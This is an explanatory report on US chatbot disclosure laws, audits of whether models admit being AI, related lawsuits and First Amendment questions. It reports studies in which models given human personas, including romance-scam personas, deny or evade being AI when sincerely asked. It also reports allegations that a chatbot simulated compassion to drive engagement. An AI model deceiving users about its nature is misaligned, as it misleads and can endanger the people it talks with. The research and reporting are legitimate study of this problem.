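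All the human experiments in the table used adults, while most of the American limits on chatbot behaviour protect minors. It would be hard to justify a trial that randomly gave fifteen-year-olds a chatbot designed to make them attached. Reminders are easier to study, because from 2027 some states will require them every hour for minors and others every three hours. Researchers could compare the two groups of states if companies let them see how long young users stay after each reminder and how those users feel.

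## Can these rules be enforced, and are they lawful?

A disclosure rule protects people only if AI systems follow it. The simplest way to check is to ask the system whether it is an AI, as a suspicious customer would.

### Do AI systems admit what they are?

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models in text, and two of them also by voice, whether they were human. They phrased the question in 20 ways, such as "Are you a human?", and varied the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a business gives a model and that users don't normally see.

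With a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models admitted to being an AI almost every time. With a prompt that gave them a human name and age, most admitted it less than half the time. When instructed not to say they were AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time in text. The researchers then added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the prompts, but the rate stayed below 25%.

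Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger audit from the UK's AI Security Institute, included newer ones and used questions from 784 people in 49 countries. It gave 17 text models and six speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and Google's models were among the lowest. The rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 13% for its older GPT-4o.

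The researchers then tested the three best models of each kind with different system prompts.

| System prompt | Direct questions that got a clear admission |
|---|---|
| No role | 75% to 91% |
| A role, such as a customer service agent | 52% to 78% |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |

*RealityTest* counted evasive answers as failures, but their legality may vary by state. A chatbot that replies "That's a deep question" hasn't claimed to be human, so it might comply with Washington's ban on such claims, but it would still violate Utah's requirement to answer a customer who asks whether they are talking to a machine.

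A business that wants to comply can make its model disclose that it is an AI more often by adding one sentence to its instructions. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 downloadable models by asking where their expertise came from. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers under neutral instructions but in only 36% when playing a professional. In a further test, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26%. Gausen and colleagues' results suggest that such a sentence helps much less if the business has also told the model to hide what it is.

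### What counts as asking?

Utah's general rule applies only when a customer makes a clear and unambiguous request. *RealityTest* asked people what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI, and only 31% of their replies were direct questions. Some people instead asked questions such as "Are you married?" or suggested a video call. About 37% of replies made no clear attempt to find out, partly because some people misunderstood the task. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. A rule like Utah's could therefore fail to help many people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI.

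The wording of a direct question also affected the answer more than the choice of model did. A regulator who repeats "Are you an AI?" will learn little about how a chatbot answers everyone else, so an audit needs many different questions. If a system fails in a share *q* of independent tests, the number needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure is:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q)*

That is 59 tests for a system that fails 5% of the time and 299 for one that fails 1% of the time. A regulator can run that many text chats in minutes, but phone calls take longer.

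### The companies' own rules

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Yet in *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from almost 90% to below 5% when the system prompt told it never to say it was AI. Some of the failures may have been evasive answers, and the model may have treated some questions as part of a fiction, so the result doesn't show that it lied 95% of the time.

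OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, to which it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Companies can rewrite such documents whenever they like. The documents are most useful to regulators as public promises, because breaking a promise to customers may count as deception under ordinary consumer law.

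Earlier models failed to disclose that they were AI even when the question was plainly sincere. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona of the kind a romance scammer might use. One test message said the user was uncomfortable talking to an AI "masquerading as a human" and asked whether it was one. Across five such messages, each sent 20 times to each model, none of the models ever said it was an AI.

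### Large companies, fraudsters and downloadable models

Disclosure laws are easier to enforce against large providers, which have a known address, money to pay fines and a reputation to lose, than against romance scammers, who have none of these. Scammers are also already committing a crime with much heavier penalties than a missing label would bring. A disclosure law gives prosecutors one more charge, but they still have to find the scammer.

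Rules that reach only legitimate companies would still cover most of the encounters that confuse people. In a survey for *RealityTest*, 63% of 503 British adults said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of their examples involved businesses, especially customer service, and few involved fraud. Some of these businesses probably don't mean to deceive anyone. A company may label the chat window on its website but forget to add a disclosure to the phone line that runs on the same model. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that businesses using another company's chatbot may have limited knowledge of what it can do and limited control over it.

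Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks directly, whatever role they are playing. A companion chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", since that is a role, but not to "Are you human?" The researchers considered a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", but rejected it, partly because attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore.

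They argue that businesses further down the supply chain couldn't remove this kind of disclosure the way they can remove a label. That is plausible for a business that reaches a model through its developer's servers. The developer could also search its customers' system prompts for instructions such as "Never say you are AI." But someone who downloads a model can retrain it and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The approach also doesn't help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a clone of their child's voice begging for ransom money.

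### What people conclude from a missing label

If honest companies label their AI systems and criminals don't, people may assume that any unlabelled voice is human. This assumption is partly reasonable. Let *a* be the share of callers that are AI and *c* the share of those that say so. Then:

*share of unlabelled callers that are AI = a(1 − c) ÷ (1 − ac)*

In a hypothetical example, 40 of every 100 callers are AI, and 30 of those 40 identify themselves. Only 10 of the 70 unlabelled callers are then AI, or about 14%, so an unlabelled caller is more likely to be human than callers overall. But if five of the AI callers are fraudsters and none of them identifies itself, fraudsters make up half of the unlabelled AI callers, compared with an eighth of all AI callers. Someone who becomes less wary on hearing no label would lower their guard with all five fraudsters.

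The closest well-known evidence comes from fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. The effect could be smaller or absent for AI notices on phone calls, because these notices don't mark anything as false and calls differ from headlines. Governments could reduce any such effect by telling people that a notice proves a caller is AI, but that a missing notice doesn't prove the caller is human.

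### Three ways to write a rule

A rule's wording affects how easily companies can follow or evade it. A legislature could ban a feature ("no human voice"), an impression ("nothing that would mislead a reasonable person") or an outcome ("nothing that fosters dependence").

| Test | How a regulator could check it | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature** | Examine the product | Get the same effect from a feature the rule doesn't mention |
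| **Impression** | Show the product to people and ask what they think it is | Argue that the people fooled were not reasonable |
| **Outcome** | Follow users for weeks and compare them with similar people | Blame the outcome on the users' earlier problems |

A rule about an AI system's features is easy to check only if it is precise. Software could detect a 30 Hz ring modulator in a recording, but "human voice" has no equally precise definition. If a legislature listed breaths and hesitations, a company could leave them out and use warmer wording to make the system seem human.

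An impression rule is harder to evade because it covers any trick that fools people, but it's hard to decide how many people the system has to fool. In Li and colleagues' tests, the most convincing voice system passed for human with 31% of judges. California's SB 243 doesn't specify whether that would be enough to mislead "a reasonable person". It also isn't always clear which systems such a law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that someone would have to decide whether a customer's repeated conversations with a chatbot amount to a sustained relationship.

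An outcome rule most directly targets the harm legislators care about, but a company can't be sure in advance that it complies. When Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in 2025, he vetoed another bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He feared it could amount to a total ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, raises a similar concern about the GUARD Act, which carries fines of up to $100,000 per violation. The group predicts in The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* that companies facing such uncertainty will make their chatbots harder to access, remove features or shut minors out altogether.

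For identity disclosure, a legislature can combine the first two tests by requiring a notice wherever a system would mislead a reasonable person and treating any company that uses a specified notice as compliant. This gives companies certainty and regulators something simple to check. A legislature can't do the same for dependence, because nobody knows of a feature that reliably prevents it.

### What prosecutors have used so far

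The most prominent state cases against chatbot companies rely mainly on general consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, rather than the disclosure laws. The companion chatbot laws in California and New York are still new, and SB 1001 requires proof that a company meant to deceive people.

Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, comes closest to alleging deception about identity. Lawyers whose firm advises companies on such cases describe it in Bloomberg Government as the first state action over an AI chatbot. Kentucky says the company failed to disclose that its characters could assure children they were real. It also objects that some characters had labels such as "psychologist" and "doctor".

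On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to simulate human compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Iowa's attorney general, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), accused OpenAI of "pretending to be their fake friend". Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, asking the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

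The claims about compassion concern what users think lies behind ChatGPT's kind words, which they could misjudge even if they knew it was a machine. An identity disclosure would not correct that. To win on this point alone, a state would probably have to show that the apparent compassion was likely to mislead reasonable users about something important. That could be hard, because most people in Kirk and colleagues' trial still didn't believe AI was conscious after a month with a chatbot.

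Arizona's argument avoids some of this difficulty. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the state argues that ChatGPT's friendliness leads people to give its advice more weight than it deserves, which could be true even of people who know the friendliness is artificial. The experiments on warmth and trust are relevant to that claim, but the state would still need evidence about ChatGPT itself.

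OpenAI responds that it has protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI separately in November. The accusations reported in KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) concern deceptive safety claims and dangerous models, not a missing AI notice.

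The states are seeking money and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. A settlement could therefore limit its emotional language without a vote by any legislature. Meta agreed in August to new child safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to influence other plaintiffs and lawmakers even if it fails.

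### Can a government make a company say "I am an AI"?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and its power to make people speak. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. Lawyers call this compelled speech. Companies are also protected from it, so a mandatory AI notice needs a legal justification.

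Courts are more lenient about factual notices in advertising and sales. The leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned a lawyer whose advertisement said clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. A state can generally require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

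*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of this test. California had required two notices from centres that counsel pregnant women, many of which oppose abortion. One notice, for licensed clinics, told women that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

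California also lost on its rule that unlicensed centres must say they were not licensed medical facilities, a plain fact about themselves, much like "I am an AI". The Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice. It also found the burden too heavy, since a centre might have to print the notice in its advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

A one-sentence notice at the start of a conversation should pass the test because it is true and short, describes the company's own product, and prevents a mistake that people have been shown to make. California's SB 243 fits the test especially well because, for adults, it requires the notice only where a chatbot would otherwise mislead a reasonable person.

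New York's three-hour reminders are easier to challenge in court, because they also go to people who aren't confused. The state would have to rely on a purpose other than preventing deception, such as preventing dependence. Some federal appeals courts accept such purposes, but the state would still need to show that the problem is real and the burden justified. That could be difficult, because no experiments show that reminders weaken attachment. A law requiring companies to say that AI has no feelings would be even harder to defend, since a company could argue that the statement is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

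### Political and artistic bots

The lenient test covers commercial speech, but California's SB 1001 also applies to bots that try to influence votes. US courts give political speech much stronger protection, including a right to publish anonymously.

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo accept that some disclosure laws are justified but argue against broad ones. If the authorities suspect that an anonymous account is a bot, its owner may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise. Some bots are also art or satire whose effect depends on the audience not knowing they are bots. Lamo and Calo therefore favour narrow laws aimed at particular harms.

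They wrote before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation on almost any subject, so the case for disclosure is stronger now. Their point about anonymity is stronger too, because as AI gets better at imitating people, it becomes harder for a person to prove they are human without giving a name or showing a face.

### Why it is harder to ban emotional language

Requiring a company to say "I am an AI" leaves it free to say everything else it wants to, while banning it from saying "I missed you" restricts speech because of its meaning. US courts usually uphold a restriction based on meaning only if it serves a compelling purpose and limits no more speech than necessary.

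Protecting children is a compelling purpose, but that alone doesn't make a law constitutional. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression, and the law didn't cover other violent media. New York could face the same objections. The best experiments on relationship-seeking chatbots used adults, and a novel can flatter or move a fifteen-year-old as much as a chatbot can. The state could answer that chatbots, unlike novels, can reply to users, remember what they say and urge them to stay.

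The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech, so Washington has a good argument for stopping a paid AI companion from claiming to be human. New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions would be harder to defend, because a compliment isn't necessarily false and people value many opinions that no one actually holds.

States can also argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. The best-known ruling on this came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after spending hours every day with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

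Early in the case, the judge left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, although the ruling is sometimes taken to mean that it doesn't. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling. If courts concluded that the output was not speech, states could restrict emotional language much as they regulate the design of any product. They would still have to justify compulsory notices, because a notice is the company's own statement to its customers.

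A case about fake nude images could also affect chatbot laws. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is reviewing a Minnesota law that holds companies liable for such images even if they were not at fault. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the decision to help settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can punish it. Iowa and Nebraska have chatbot laws that take effect in 2027, and federal courts there would have to follow the decision. New York's courts would not, but a ruling against Minnesota would encourage challenges to New York's law, which has no general exception for companies that took reasonable care.

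### Challenges to similar laws

No legal challenge to a chatbot law itself had become widely known by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that the laws are valid, because most don't take effect until 2027 and companies often wait to sue until a law is about to apply.

Lawsuits over social media give a better idea of what to expect. On 13 November the trade group NetChoice asked a federal court to strike down a New York law requiring mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that another court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects that the state wants websites to act as its "mouthpieces" by displaying messages it has scripted.

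An AI notice is less vulnerable to this argument because nobody disputes that ChatGPT is an AI, whereas scientists disagree about how social media affects mental health. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to the social media labels, because the company has to pass on a judgement about its own product.

NetChoice is also challenging an Arkansas law against design features that could "cause" a user to become addicted to social media or develop an eating disorder, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A decision on that law would show how courts treat laws that judge a design by its effect on users, including any future ban on chatbots that foster dependence.

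### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. The technology industry has long wanted one national rule for AI, but 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

President Trump has taken the industry's side. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them, but not those that protect children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a judge that a particular law was invalid. States have kept legislating anyway. Congress had still done little to regulate AI when New York's governor signed the law on unsafe features in late October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

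The bills in Congress could change this, depending on their wording. If a national rule requiring a notice every three hours were only a minimum, New York could keep its own rule and Connecticut could still require hourly reminders for minors. Connecticut would lose those hourly reminders if the national rule barred states from requiring more frequent notices. A law that overrode only state disclosure rules might leave in place Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human, because that ban limits what a chatbot says and doesn't require a notice.
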